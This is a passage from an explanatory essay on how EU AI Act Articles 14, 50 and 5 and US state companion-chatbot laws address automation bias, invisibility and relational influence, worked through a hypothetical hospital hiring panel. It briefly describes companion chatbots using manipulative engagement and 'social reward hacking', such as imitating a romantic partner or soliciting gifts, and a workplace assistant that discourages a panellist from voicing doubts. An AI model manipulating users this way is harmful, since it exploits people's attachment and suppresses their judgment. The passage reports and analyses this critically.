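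This problem is less serious when the question has a definite answer. Laux and Ruschemeier think recreating a past decision as an experiment would probably cost too much. But the hospital could put a few invented CVs that lack the required registration near the top of its lists and count how many the panel approved. This would test the whole procedure without anyone having to prove what Daniel was thinking.

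Awareness of automation bias is also only a limited remedy. In Skitka's simulator, students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many unannounced events. Laux and Ruschemeier want Article 14 to require measures that work, and they want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

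For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 goes beyond awareness and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because pairs who shared the monitoring in Skitka's simulator made about as many errors as people working alone.

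Article 14 does not yet apply to hiring software. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendment moved the date for high-risk uses such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Article 50 and the limits of disclosure

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, no later than the first interaction. This duty appears to address invisibility, and the European Commission says it is also meant to prevent overreliance. The EU is therefore using disclosure partly to counter automation bias, even though the Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI.

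The duty also leaves out the systems for which the invisibility account is most convincing. The European Commission's guidelines exclude recommender systems and background decision-support tools whose output people can see but not respond to, so the duty doesn't cover news feeds or the hospital's ranking software. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

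Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital's applicants should therefore learn about the software. Daniel should too, if the hospital assigns him to oversee it. But if someone in the personnel office oversees it instead, the panel could apparently still receive an unmarked list.

Robin is different because it replies to people. Article 50 makes an exception when it is obvious to people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission gives the example of an internal human-resources assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, and Robin's provider might try to rely on this. But the guidelines, which are not binding, limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt. There would be plenty of doubt about a participant called Robin that posts among colleagues, unless someone had told the panel it was AI. Even with a label, Robin could keep challenging Ines as before.

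### Rules about manipulation and companionship

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closer to regulating relational influence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in harmful ways. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so it could in principle protect a panel. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that several conditions must hold at once, including that the technique materially distorts behaviour and that it causes harm or is reasonably likely to. Robin's questions are discouraging, but they are not deceptive, and nobody designed them to manipulate Ines.

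Article 5 also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with narrow exceptions. To measure a group's climate, the hospital should therefore not have software judge from Ines's face or voice whether she feels safe. It could use an anonymous survey instead.

Some American states have made rules specifically for companion chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and centres on disclosure and safety measures, such as referring users with suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

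Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that go further. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. Examples in IAPP's *A View from DC* include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

These restrictions address what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking, and they apply to the chatbot's conduct as well as to what users know about it. Reminders that a companion is an AI, which the European Commission also considers likely to be necessary, seem a weaker remedy for attachment, because people in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study became attached to a system they knew was an AI. Those participants were adults, so Washington's restrictions on engagement techniques would not protect them. Laws about companions also offer little help to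 someone whom a workplace assistant discourages from speaking.

### The hiring panel under each set of remedies

If the hospital adopts only the remedies for automation bias, each panellist reads the ten CVs without seeing the software's scores and records a vote with a reason. Daniel writes "no registration", so to follow the software he would have to overrule his own written objection. Reading ten CVs at six minutes each takes an hour, twenty minutes more than the panel had. But Daniel may still read the first few CVs more kindly if they arrive in the software's order, and Ines still has to face Robin afterwards.

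If only the remedies for invisibility are applied, Daniel learns from a note that software ranked the applicants, favours long CVs and does not check registration. He can then try to discount the order of the list, although shuffling the CVs would be more reliable. But he might still follow the software's recommendation, as he did in the first version of the case, when he also knew about it. Ines knows from a label that Robin is an AI, but she may still find its questions discouraging.

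If the panel adopts only the relational remedies, Robin waits until all three people have given their views and then questions the ranking instead of Ines's doubts. Members also anonymously report any doubts they have not posted. Ines's objection has a better chance of being heard, but only because she noticed a problem. If nobody had opened the applicant's CV, a friendlier discussion could have led the panel to agree more quickly on an unregistered nurse.

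The hospital could combine all these measures and still overlook the fifty applicants whom the software did not pass to the panel. Telling them about the software would not get their CVs read. The panel could spend another hour reading ten of the fifty CVs, chosen at random. If the software had wrongly excluded five of the fifty applicants, the panel would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of them.
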